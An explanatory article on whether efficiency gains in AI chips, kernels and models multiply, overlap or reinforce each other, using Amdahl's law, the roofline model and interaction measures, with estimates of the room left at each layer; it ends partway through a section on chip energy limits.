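# Do AI speedups in hardware, kernels and models multiply? Stacked gains, their limits and co-design

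## What is the claim that small speedups multiply into a large one?

The speed and cost of an AI system depend on the chip, the low-level code that runs on it, and the model itself. Engineers can improve each separately, and the work is usually done by different people, often at different companies. If a chip designer, a programmer and a model researcher each double the efficiency of their part, the gains might multiply and make the whole system eight times as fast. The system might be only twice as fast, however, if all three improvements address the same bottleneck. Some people in the industry argue that designing the three parts together could produce a hundredfold gain. Whether the gains multiply affects what AI will cost and how quickly forecasters should expect it to improve.

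Engineers call these levels layers: the hardware, the kernels and the model. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices.

### One token on one chip

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, often over weeks, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) splits inference into two phases. The chip first processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, which is called prefill. It then generates the answer token by token, which is called decode, and must finish each token before starting the next. According to *A3C3* (2026), each decode step requires moving all the weights from memory to the arithmetic units.

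*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research arm, describes a chip based on Nvidia's Blackwell processor. Its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, and its arithmetic units can perform 2.25 million billion operations a second. If the chip runs a model with 70 billion one-byte weights for a single user, fetching the 70 gigabytes of weights takes about 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes about 0.06 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the arithmetic units, is therefore the bottleneck, the resource that sets the running time.

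All three layers affect those 17.5 milliseconds. Suppose an inefficient kernel fetches the weights at only half the rate the memory allows, so that a token takes 35 milliseconds. A better kernel cuts this to 17.5, and a new chip with twice the memory bandwidth cuts it to 8.75. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts it to about 4.4. This last change, called quantisation, belongs to the model layer and works only if the model's quality survives it. Together, the three doublings in speed make an eightfold gain, even though the parts weren't specially designed to work together.

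Arguments about such gains often use two measures, utilisation and end-to-end speedup. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program achieves. In the example with one user, it is below half a percent. Operators raise it by batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them for many users' tokens. End-to-end speedup is the old time for the whole task divided by the new time, and it can be far smaller than the speedup of a part. For example, if a kernel takes a fifth of the running time, making it twice as fast makes the whole task only 1.11 times as fast. This is an instance of Amdahl's law.

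### Patel's hundredfold

A strong version of the claim comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in a 2026 podcast interview with two partners of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In the summary at the top of *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Sequoia wrote that optimising model, kernels and silicon together "turns a 2x here and a 2x there into 100x". A reader could take this for ordinary compounding, in which six doublings give 64x and seven give 128x, so an industry that keeps finding doublings will eventually reach 100x.

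Patel made a different and bolder claim. He counted three gains of 2x, one for each layer, and said that with joint optimisation, "instead of being multiplicative to 8x, it's actually 100x". So there are three ways the same gains might combine:

| How three 2x gains combine | Result | Equivalent in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| They add: each contributes one more unit of the original speed | 4x | 2 |
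| They multiply | 8x | 3 |
| They exceed the product, as in Patel's example | 100x | 6.6 |

For multiplication alone to reach 100x, each of the three layers would have to improve about 4.6 times. In Patel's figures each layer only doubles, which gives 8x, so the fit between the layers has to contribute a further factor of 12.5, more than the three layers contribute together.

Shaun Maguire, one of the interviewers, had suggested that most of the gains of the last three years came from hardware, and Patel disagreed. He estimated that the best-tuned deployments of DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open models, improved about 30x between Nvidia's Hopper chips and their Blackwell successors. He thought the model layer had gained more still, since a small recent model now outperforms the GPT-4 of three years earlier, and he estimated that the cost of equal quality falls about 60x a year. But he said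 the biggest gains came when a laboratory optimised all three layers at once, which engineers call hardware-software co-design. DeepSeek's third model contains many "experts", sub-networks of which only a few run for any one token. According to Patel, the shapes of those experts suit Hopper, while the next version suits Blackwell and Huawei's chips. Google's TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, though he considers them excellent processors.

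This evidence is relevant because if a model runs well on one chip and badly on another, the value of a better model depends on the chip, and multiplying two separately measured gains will give the wrong answer. But it does not establish the size of the effect. Patel described no case in which three measured doublings became a hundredfold gain. He also said that the layers' contributions are hard to disentangle, and if so, nobody can know that each would have been 2x without the joint work. The 100x figure is best read as an emphatic way of saying that joint work yields more than the product of the separate gains.

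### A related claim from chip designers

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created the chip-layout system AlphaChip at Google and then founded Ricursive Intelligence, make a similar case without giving a figure for the multiplier. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Goldie pointed out that the GPU began as a graphics processor, which people later repurposed for neural networks because it multiplies large matrices well. She argued that matching models to hardware more closely would yield more "effective compute" and hence more capable models.

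Mirhoseini added that not much co-design of chips and models is possible at present, because designing a chip takes so much longer than inventing a new AI method. Patel says that the best laboratories already do it, but the two mostly mean different things by co-design. In Patel's examples, engineers shape a model to suit a particular generation of chip. Mirhoseini wants chip and model to evolve together, and the pace of AI research makes this difficult. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) notes in *Beyond Moore's Law* that co-design traditionally assumed nearly stable workloads over cycles of several years, whereas generative models change every few months or even weeks.

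Everyone quoted so far in favour of co-design has something to gain from it. SemiAnalysis sells research to institutional clients. Companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have contributed computing to its public benchmark, which is the source of the 30x figure, and Patel values the donated hardware at more than $50 million. A fund bearing his firm's name filed a notice with the US securities regulator in July 2026, according to PipelineRoad's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). Ricursive sells faster chip design, which Mirhoseini says is missing. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Ricursive, reported that it raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. Nvidia's venture arm and Sequoia were among the investors. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* had announced the firm's stake, and Sequoia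 also hosted both interviews.

None of this makes the claim false, but Patel was skeptical of one attempt to act on it. Sequoia has backed a company run by Naveen Rao that is trying to reinvent the chips, the software and the model at the same time. Patel told his hosts that this was exciting but probably would not work, then softened this to say that it would not work quickly.

### The case against

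The opposing argument can start from the same 17.5 milliseconds. If the chip designer had doubled the arithmetic rate without changing the memory, the token would arrive no sooner, because fetching the weights would take just as long. Chips have developed in roughly this way. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. A review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that future gains will come more from reducing data movement than from adding arithmetic.

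Davies and colleagues calculated that quadrupling memory bandwidth would give each user of a large model only about three times as many tokens a second, because the many chips that share the model must also synchronise with one another, and faster memory does not shorten that delay. They concluded that designers would need smaller models, shorter contexts or ways of generating more tokens in parallel to achieve improvements beyond tenfold.

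Tim Dettmers (2025), known for his work on quantisation, argues more generally against expecting gains to pile up in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He writes that independent ideas can have a large joint effect, but most ideas in a mature field refine one another, so the gain from each new idea partly overlaps with earlier gains. He also argues that each layer eventually runs out of improvements. He holds that GPUs reached their best performance per unit of cost around 2018, and that manufacturers have since added features that can be added only once: 16-bit arithmetic, then dedicated matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers expected improvements at the level of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

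He also predicted in December 2025 that scaling models up would bring gains for one or perhaps two more years. That period has not ended yet, although Patel said in 2026 that models were improving faster than they had been a year earlier. The argument about shared bottlenecks does not depend on whether the forecast is right.

Dan Fu, who leads kernel work at the AI cloud company Together AI and so has his own professional stake, replied to this line of thinking that current chips can deliver much more performance. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he puts utilisation at around 20% in leading training runs and often in single digits for inference, and thinks better co-design could bring the next order-of-magnitude gain.

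The dispute depends on whether better software can fix low utilisation or whether it is a symptom of another limit. A training run at 20% utilisation can speed up at most fivefold before it reaches the chip's peak. For inference, low utilisation can overstate how much better kernels would help. Davies and colleagues found that Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, performs about 42 operations for each byte fetched when 32 users share the chips at long contexts. Their Blackwell-like chip could perform about 560 in the time it takes to fetch that byte, so utilisation stays near 7% however good the kernels are. Raising it requires changing the model so that it needs fewer bytes, or the chip so that bytes arrive faster. Sceptics take this as proof of a hard limit, while advocates of co-design see it as the reason to work on all the layers together. Patel and his critics are closer here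 than their conclusions suggest. When Maguire put it to him that some bottleneck would always lag behind, Patel agreed and named memory as a leading example.

### Why forecasters care

People who forecast AI progress usually use effective compute, which is the physical computation spent on a model multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. They measure that efficiency with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better training method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as f(C) when an old method uses an amount of computation C and a new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). Writing the gain as a function of C allows it to differ between small and large training runs. A run of 10²⁵ operations by a method with a gain of 3 counts as 3 × 10²⁵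 operations of the old method.

The gain is hard to estimate even when hardware is excluded. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that compute efficiency improves about 4x a year (95% range 1x to 10x) when calibrated with Meta's Llama 2 models and about 20x a year (7x to 50x) with Llama 3.1.

Chips and kernels enter through the physical term, since a given budget buys more computation when chips are cheaper and programs use them better. Multiplying all the gains together assumes that progress in one layer doesn't change the value of progress in the others. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the efficiency of the whole stack as a product of terms for silicon, number formats, model architecture and systems software, but warns that the formula is only a heuristic because the terms interact strongly. A forecast based on the product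 will overestimate the pace of progress if gains in different layers mostly undercut each other, and underestimate it if Patel is right that they reinforce each other.

Lu cites an estimate that algorithms for one image-recognition task doubled in efficiency every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, an eightfold gain takes four years and a hundredfold gain almost nine. He also cites a much faster trend, in which the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280x in two years. At that rate, the same two gains would take about nine months and about 20 months. Capability improves more modestly, because a model's prediction error falls only slowly as computation grows. With the exponent that Lu uses for illustration, eight times the compute removes about 12% of the error that training can still remove, and a hundred times the compute removes about 25%.

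## When do speedups multiply, and when do they overlap or reinforce each other?

Forecasts that multiply the gains of the layers start from an identity:

cost per token = operations per token ÷ (peak rate × utilisation) × price per second

The price is what an operator pays for one second of a chip's time. The number of operations per token depends on the model, while the peak rate and the price depend on the hardware. Good kernels raise utilisation.

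A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 chip has a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes a rent of $2 an hour. At 20% utilisation, a million tokens then cost about 4.5 cents. If engineers halve the operations per token, double the peak rate and double the utilisation, the cost falls eightfold, to about 0.6 cents.

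The gains multiply exactly when a change to one factor leaves the others unchanged. Often it changes another factor too, usually utilisation. Suppose utilisation is 20% because the operator serves 59 users at once. Each step, reading the 16 gigabytes of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for all 59 tokens takes just under one. As in the example with a single user, a chip with twice the peak rate and the same memory would be no faster, so utilisation would drop to 10% and the cost would not change.

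Storing each weight in one byte instead of two has the opposite effect. The number of operations and the peak rate stay the same, but the reading time halves, so utilisation rises to 40% and the cost halves. A change to the model has improved utilisation, the term that seemed to depend on the kernels. The identity holds in all these cases, so it cannot predict whether two gains will multiply. *How to Scale Your Model*, the online textbook that contains the chapter by Austin and colleagues, similarly warns model researchers that a 20% gain on benchmarks is irrelevant if hardware efficiency falls by 20%.

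Predicting utilisation requires a model of how long each part of a task takes. Two simple models cover most cases. Amdahl's law adds these times together, and the roofline model takes the longest.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a task takes one unit of time, and an improvement makes a share p of it s times as fast. That share now takes p/s, and the remainder still takes 1 − p. The end-to-end speedup is therefore

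S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

If three doublings all apply to the same 80% of a task, the first cuts the total time from 1 to 0.6, a speedup of 1.67x. The second raises the overall speedup to 2.5x and the third to 3.3x, well short of the 8x they would give if they applied to the whole task. Further doublings could never raise it past 5x. Each doubling gains less than the last because the other 20% of the task takes up a growing share of the total time, reaching two thirds after the third doubling.

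Two separate effects explain the gap between 8x and 3.3x. The first is dilution. Each doubling, tested alone on the whole task, gives only 1.67x because it leaves a fifth of the work unchanged. End-to-end measurements already include this effect. Three gains of 1.67x would multiply to 4.6x, but the task reaches only 3.3x. This second shortfall is overlap, meaning that the changes together gain less than the product of their separate gains. Measuring each change alone does not reveal it.

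The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer, but his paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967) gave no formula. He was defending single processors against proposals for machines with many parallel processors. He wrote that for about ten years, 40% of executed instructions had gone on managing data, and that this housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. He estimated that it would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. People usually remember the paper for this kind of limit, but Amdahl also concluded that parallel and sequential progress depend on each other, because effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

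Under Amdahl's law, the combined gain from two speedups can exceed the product of their separate gains. Suppose a task has two halves that take equal time and run one after the other. Doubling the speed of either half speeds up the whole task by 1.33x. Doubling both gives 2x, more than the product of 1.78x. Once the first half is faster, the second takes up two thirds of the remaining time, so doubling its speed gains 1.5x instead of 1.33x. In general, if one change saves a fraction a of the original time and another saves a fraction b from a different part, their combined speedup is 1/(1 − a − b). The product of their separate speedups is 1/(1 − a − b + ab), which is always smaller.

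Two changes that each save 5% of the original time give a 1.111x speedup together, only slightly more than the product of their individual speedups, 1.108x. The gap grows with the savings. Two changes that each save 45% give 1.8x alone, for a product of 3.3x, but they give 10x together because they remove 90% of the original time.

Patel's three doublings could become a hundredfold gain only if a change that gives 2x on its own makes something far more than twice as fast once the other layers have changed too. In the last example, each change made its half of the task ten times as fast, but the slow other half limited the overall gain until both changes were in place. Likewise, if a task has three equal parts and engineers make each of them 100 times as fast, each change gives 1.5x alone and all three together give 100x. But if no change more than doubles the speed of anything it touches,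 three changes cannot give more than 8x, since each can at most halve the time that any part takes.

Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of a task leaves the rest unchanged, which may not hold in practice. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) tests optimisations of a system that compresses data with a language model. When the system ran the model on Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software, the coding step took 58.2% of the time, so improving that step alone should give an overall speedup of at most 2.39x. One optimisation gave 2.18x, about as the law predicts. On a different engine, Transformers, the coding step took 89.9% of the time, which puts the limit at 9.9x, but the same optimisation gave 18.96x. Either it also shortened work outside the coding step, or that step took a larger share of the time than the profile showed.

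### The roofline model

Adding up times is right for parts that take turns. On a chip, however, the arithmetic units can process one block of weights while the memory delivers the next. If the two run fully in parallel, the total time is whichever of them is longer:

time = max(operations ÷ peak rate, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

This is the roofline model, which *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) introduced in terms of speed instead of time. A program's operational intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it fetches from memory. The maximum speed it can attain is the smaller of the chip's peak rate and memory bandwidth times intensity. On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises and then goes flat, like a roof. The corner, called the ridge point, is the lowest intensity at which a program can reach the chip's peak rate.

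Williams and his colleagues compared two AMD processors that fit the same socket and therefore had the same memory channels. The newer Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak rate of the older X2. The ridge point, which is the lowest intensity at which a program can reach the peak rate, rose from 1 operation per byte to 4.4. A program with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the extra arithmetic, and one with an intensity of 2 could gain about 1.7x. The median intensity was 0.60 when the researchers ran four scientific kernels on four computers.

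The same reasoning shows how two improvements can overlap. Suppose a step needs 4 milliseconds of memory time and 1 millisecond of arithmetic, and the two run at the same time. Cutting memory traffic fourfold, for example by storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16, makes the step four times as fast. A different method that halves the traffic makes it twice as fast. Together they reduce the memory time to half a millisecond, but the arithmetic still takes 1 millisecond, so the combined gain is 4x, the same as with the first method alone, rather than the 8x that multiplying the gains would give.

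Quantisation and speculative decoding might form such a pair. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so one read of the weights can serve several tokens. *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization* (2025) argues that because both methods relieve the memory bottleneck, though in different ways, engineers need to test how well they work together.

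The result reverses when memory and arithmetic each take 1 millisecond. Halving either one alone gains nothing, because the other still takes 1 millisecond, but halving both gives a 2x speedup. By Austin and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit matrix multiplication on Google's TPU v5e chip takes equal time on memory and arithmetic at a batch of about 240 tokens. Changing the model to store its weights in 8 bits halves the memory traffic, but the step takes as long as before if the arithmetic stays at 16 bits. The hardware can also do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, but that doesn't help a model that computes in 16 bits. A model that uses 8 bits for both storage and arithmetic runs about twice as fast.

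Changes within a single layer can depend on each other in the same way. Williams and colleagues drew lower "ceilings" under the roof to show the limits on a program that lacks some optimisation. On the Opteron X2, code that used the processor's parallel instructions poorly could reach 2.2 billion operations a second, and fixing this raised the limit to 8.8 billion. Code that placed its data badly could draw 4.8 gigabytes a second from memory, and better placement raised this to 11. For a kernel that performs one operation per byte, fixing the instructions alone raises the limit from 2.2 to 4.8 billion operations a second, a gain of 2.2x. Fixing the placement alone gains nothing. Fixing both raises the limit to 8.8 billion, a gain of 4x.

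Real programs fall between the two models, because memory transfers and arithmetic rarely overlap perfectly. The true time lies between the longer of the two times and their sum, and Austin and colleagues note that these bounds differ by at most a factor of two. That is accurate enough to find a bottleneck, but the gains in dispute are also a factor of two, so the roofline alone is not enough to settle a claim about a single doubling.

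### Measuring the interaction

To compare such cases, let S(A) be the end-to-end speedup from change A alone, S(B) the speedup from change B alone, and S(AB) the speedup from both, all relative to the same original system. The interaction is

I = ln S(AB) − ln S(A) − ln S(B)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so I is zero when the gains multiply. A negative value means overlap. A positive value means complementarity, where the two changes together gain more than the product. Raising e to the power I gives the factor by which the joint gain differs from the product. Applied to the examples above, the formula gives:

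| Starting times and changes | How the parts run | A alone | B alone | Product | Together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doublings of the whole task | Either way | 2x | 2x | 4x | 4x | 0 |
| Memory 4 ms, arithmetic 1 ms; A cuts memory time 4x, B cuts it 2x | In turn | 2.5x | 1.67x | 4.2x | 3.3x | −0.22 |
| Same | In parallel | 4x | 2x | 8x | 4x | −0.69 |
| Memory 1 ms, arithmetic 1 ms; A halves one, B halves the other | In turn | 1.33x | 1.33x | 1.78x | 2x | +0.12 |
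| Same | In parallel | 1x | 1x | 1x | 2x | +0.69 |

In these examples, whether two speedups overlap or reinforce each other depends on whether the changes relieve the same resource or different ones. The effect is stronger when the parts run in parallel. An engineer who knows where the time goes can therefore often guess which will happen, but has to measure how large the effect is. For three layers, that means timing all eight combinations of old and new.

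The three speedups in the formula must come from the same system, but published figures rarely do. In *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas*, Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026) note that papers on inference methods nearly always use different models, GPUs, prompts and measures of quality, so their results can't be compared. They tested many methods under the same conditions and found that one kind of 4-bit quantisation cut the time per token to as little as 0.34 of the original, almost a threefold speedup. It also lost 5.9% of the model's accuracy on a mathematics test under strict scoring, mostly through badly formatted answers. A speedup that changes the quality of the output doesn't count as S in the formula. A simple form of speculative decoding, which drafts tokens by matching earlier text, ran at only 0.90 to 0.98 times the original speed, although other teams use it to save time.

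The gain from a speedup also depends on the software it is added to. *Judge Decoding* (2025) reports that Llama-70B, a large open model, produced about 45 tokens a second in an optimised framework without speculative decoding, but only about 33 in a plainer framework with one of the best speculative methods of the time. Speculative decoding also gains more in the optimised framework. Faster kernels remove delays that had slowed the small drafting model almost as much as the large one, so drafting then takes little time compared with running the large model. The kernels and the decoding method therefore reinforce each other, and a test in the plain framework would have underestimated the speedup.

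Processor researchers use a similar measure on a different scale. *Using Interaction Costs for Microarchitectural Bottleneck Analysis* (Fields, Bodík and colleagues, 2003) takes the time saved by removing two delays together and subtracts the time saved by removing each alone. If a processor waits for two pieces of data over the same period, removing one wait saves nothing and removing both saves the whole delay, so the interaction is positive. If two waits of 100 cycles follow one another while 100 cycles of arithmetic run alongside, removing either wait saves 100 cycles. Removing both also saves only 100, because the arithmetic still takes 100 cycles, so the interaction is negative.

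Logarithms would give the same signs in both of those cases, but the scales do not always agree. Doubling the speed of a whole task twice saves half the original time and then a quarter, so the speedups overlap when measured in time saved. They reinforce each other when measured in speed, because the first adds one unit of the original speed and the second adds two. They are neutral only on a logarithmic scale, which is the right one for forecasters who want to know whether to multiply speedups. An operator with a fixed workload and a bill of $100 saves $50 from the first doubling and $25 from the second, and might reasonably see diminishing returns.

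### When the rest of the system adjusts

Each comparison so far has changed one or two things and held everything else fixed, but operators retune their settings when they get a new chip. A chip that gives no gain at the old settings can give its full gain after retuning.

Erdil's model of inference shows how two changes can reinforce each other. For short prompts on a single GPU, the GPU time per token is the larger of two terms. The first is the time to read all the weights, divided by the number of users in the batch. The second is the arithmetic time for one token, which doesn't depend on the batch. The best batch size makes the two equal, and for 16-bit weights on an H100 it is about 295. Suppose a new chip doubles the peak arithmetic rate. If the operator keeps the batch at 295, reading the weights takes as long as before, so the GPU time per token doesn't change. If the operator instead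 keeps the old chip and doubles the batch, the GPU time per token still doesn't change, and each user waits twice as long for each token. Doing both halves the GPU time per token with no extra waiting, provided there are enough users to fill the larger batch. A benchmark that ran the new chip at the old batch size would miss this gain.

Erdil also works out the fastest possible response when many GPUs share one model. Adding GPUs divides up the reading of the weights, but the chips must exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network, and these exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. Beyond some point, another GPU makes the response slower. When the best number of GPUs is large, the shortest time per token is roughly proportional to

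d^(2/3) × m^(1/3)

where d is the network delay, which grows with the number of exchanges, and m is the time one GPU would need to read all the weights.

Doubling the memory bandwidth halves m, but the response gets only about 1.26x faster. Halving the bytes per weight has the same effect. Halving the exchanges gives about 1.59x, and a model designer may be able to do this by running each layer's attention and feedforward parts side by side instead of in sequence. All three changes together give about 2.5x, the product of the separate gains, so the interaction is zero. The total is 2.5x rather than 8x because each twofold improvement, whether to the chip, the number format or the architecture, makes the response less than twice as fast.

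### Why improving one layer at a time can get stuck

Economists met the same problem in the study of firms. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, analysed the shift from mass production to flexible factories, in which technology, strategy and organisation changed together. They later used the idea to explain why foreign companies that copied single Japanese business practices often failed, while some that adopted many at once succeeded. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of the others. For two yes-or-no choices with a payoff f, this means

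f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0)

The left side is the gain from the first change when the second is already in place, and the right side is the gain from the first change alone. If f is the logarithm of speed, the left side minus the right side equals the interaction I. The theory doesn't require choices to vary smoothly, so it also applies to decisions such as whether a chip supports a given number format.

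Two changes can therefore each make a system slower alone but faster together. Suppose a chip team considers giving part of the chip's area to 4-bit arithmetic, which would make the chip run current models at 0.9 times their present speed. A model team considers an architecture designed for 4-bit arithmetic, which would run at 0.9 times the present speed on current chips. The new model on the new chip would run at twice the present speed, an interaction of +0.90. But the chip team tests its idea on current models, the model team tests its idea on current chips, and both reject their ideas. Each team has made the right decision given what it held fixed, yet the system remains at half the speed it could reach. Mathematicians call such a position a local maximum because every small step from it makes things worse, although a better position exists further away.

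Knowing about the higher point may not be enough to reach it. Milgrom and Roberts observe that performance can fall below its original level until all the changes are in place, which can lead people to abandon a reform halfway. A chip takes far longer to design than a model, so a company that changed both could spend a long time at this lower level.

Teams don't have to coordinate just because their speedups reinforce each other. In the task with two equal halves, the interaction is positive, but the first doubling gains 1.33x and the second a further 1.5x, so two teams working separately would still reach 2x. They need to design together only when the first step gains nothing, loses speed, or gains too little to be worth doing. Overlap gives teams a different reason to plan together. In the example with 4 milliseconds of memory time, a team that knew about the fourfold cut in traffic would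 put off the twofold one until someone had reduced the arithmetic.

The trap may also be avoidable. Milgrom and Roberts warn that reducing each decision to two options can leave out important alternatives. In the invented example, the chip team could add 4-bit units and keep enough 16-bit units to run current models at full speed. The chip would be larger and more expensive but no slower, and the model team could then test its architecture on hardware that suits it.

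## How much room is left at each layer?

Kernels, number formats and chips have known limits, so it is possible to estimate how much they can still improve. For example, a kernel cannot use more than a chip's full capacity, and a conventional chip must use energy to erase a bit. Nobody has found a comparable limit for models.

### Kernels

If a program runs at 40% of the chip's peak, better kernels can make it at most 2.5 times as fast, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models at 38–43% utilisation on H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

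Developers reported lower figures in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives 21% for steady training on 6,144 Blackwell-generation GPUs, which leaves room for a speedup of up to 4.8x. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes language models for Turkish law, gives medians of 19–21% on up to 400 H100s. These percentages depend heavily on which peak is used. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations a second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak but about 19% of its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

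Reflection also lost time that the 21% leaves out. Its main training run lasted 21.9 days, and 77% of that time went into steps that counted towards the final model. Failures, restarts and repeated work took most of the rest, and the cluster ran other jobs for 1.7 days. After a restart, the chips also needed a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of full speed, which pulled average utilisation down to 18%. The run therefore used about 14% of the chips' peak over the whole period (77% of 18%), so a perfect run would have taken about a seventh of the time. Some of the lost time was easy to recover, and a round of fixes raised the productive share to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

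Many programs cannot reach 100% of a chip's peak matrix speed, because the matrix units have to wait for something else. *FlashAttention-4*, a kernel for attention (the operation in which each token draws on earlier ones), reaches 71% on Nvidia's B200 chip. Reaching 100% would make it 1.4x faster, but its main bottleneck when the model runs forward is the exponential function, which separate units compute. *Attn-QAT* (2026) points out that Nvidia roughly doubled the speed of matrix arithmetic between the H100 and the B200 but did not speed up the units that compute exponentials.

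The later B300 doubled the exponential rate and raised the 4-bit matrix rate 1.5x, but it kept the same amount of on-chip memory for intermediate results. In one test with long sequences, *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) found the B300 slightly slower than the older chip, at 2,945 trillion operations a second versus 2,998 trillion. The B300 in the test had fewer active cores and a slightly lower clock speed, which explains some of the difference.

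When a chip generates text for a single user, kernel speed is limited by memory bandwidth rather than peak arithmetic rate. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed a model with 7 billion weights on several GPUs and found that the H100 achieved the smallest share of its own bandwidth, so some room remains below that limit. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that a GPU can look busy for reasons that have little to do with useful work, so engineers also need to check what a utilisation figure measures.

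### Number formats

Besides halving the memory traffic and usually doubling the peak rate, halving the bits in each number cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, because a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. For the 70-billion-weight model and the chip with 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth from the first section, the savings are:

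| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Time to fetch them | Energy per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 35 ms | 1 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 17.5 ms | 1/4 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 8.8 ms | 1/16 |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | 4.4 ms | 1/64 |
| 1 | 8.8 GB | 2.2 ms | 1/256 |

A format that stores each number separately cannot go below one bit, so a model that already uses 4 bits has at most a fourfold saving in traffic left. Real formats save slightly less than the table suggests, because groups of numbers share a scale factor that takes up space. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number because it adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, while MXFP4 uses 4.25 because it adds one for every 32.

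Training in 4 bits now produces models almost as good as those trained in higher precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens. Its prediction error, or loss, stayed close to that of an 8-bit version until a small gap opened late in training, and the two scored about the same on most benchmarks. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.59% for a much smaller model. But 4-bit recipes often keep some parts of the model in higher precision, which suggests that going from 4 bits to 2 will be harder.

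The speedup from 4-bit training is also smaller than the faster arithmetic would suggest. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) trained models with 8 billion weights. In 16 bits, each GPU processed 18,800 tokens a second. Nvidia's standard 4-bit software raised this to 27,600, and Hu's kernels, which convert numbers to 4 bits in the same pass as neighbouring operations, raised it to 37,900. That is about twice the 16-bit speed, although a B200's 4-bit matrix units are four times as fast as its 16-bit ones.

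One of Hu's fast recipes, at 37,200 tokens a second, ended with a loss 2.11% above the 16-bit run. A slower one, at 27,100, kept the last four blocks of the model in 16 bits and ended 0.87% above. Removing the extra loss takes more training, which cancels part of the speedup. With Lu's illustrative exponent, removing 2.11% of the loss takes about 1.4 times the computation, and more if training cannot remove all of the loss. By this rough estimate, the faster recipe's twofold speedup is worth about 1.4x at equal quality, and the slower recipe's 1.44x is worth about 1.25x. But loss is an imperfect guide, because Hu found that the recipes ranked differently on practical tests.

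### Chips

The clearest physical limit on chips concerns energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule conventional digital chips could ever perform. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

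Here N is the number of transistors that switch (with one wire charged for each), Q is the energy per switch, C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage.

The estimate of Q starts from Landauer's principle that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Storing a bit reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times as much, and Ho and his colleagues used a range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They took N to be between 30 and 3,000. The low figure comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any time, and the high figure allows for the circuits that control it. They assumed the voltage could fall from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

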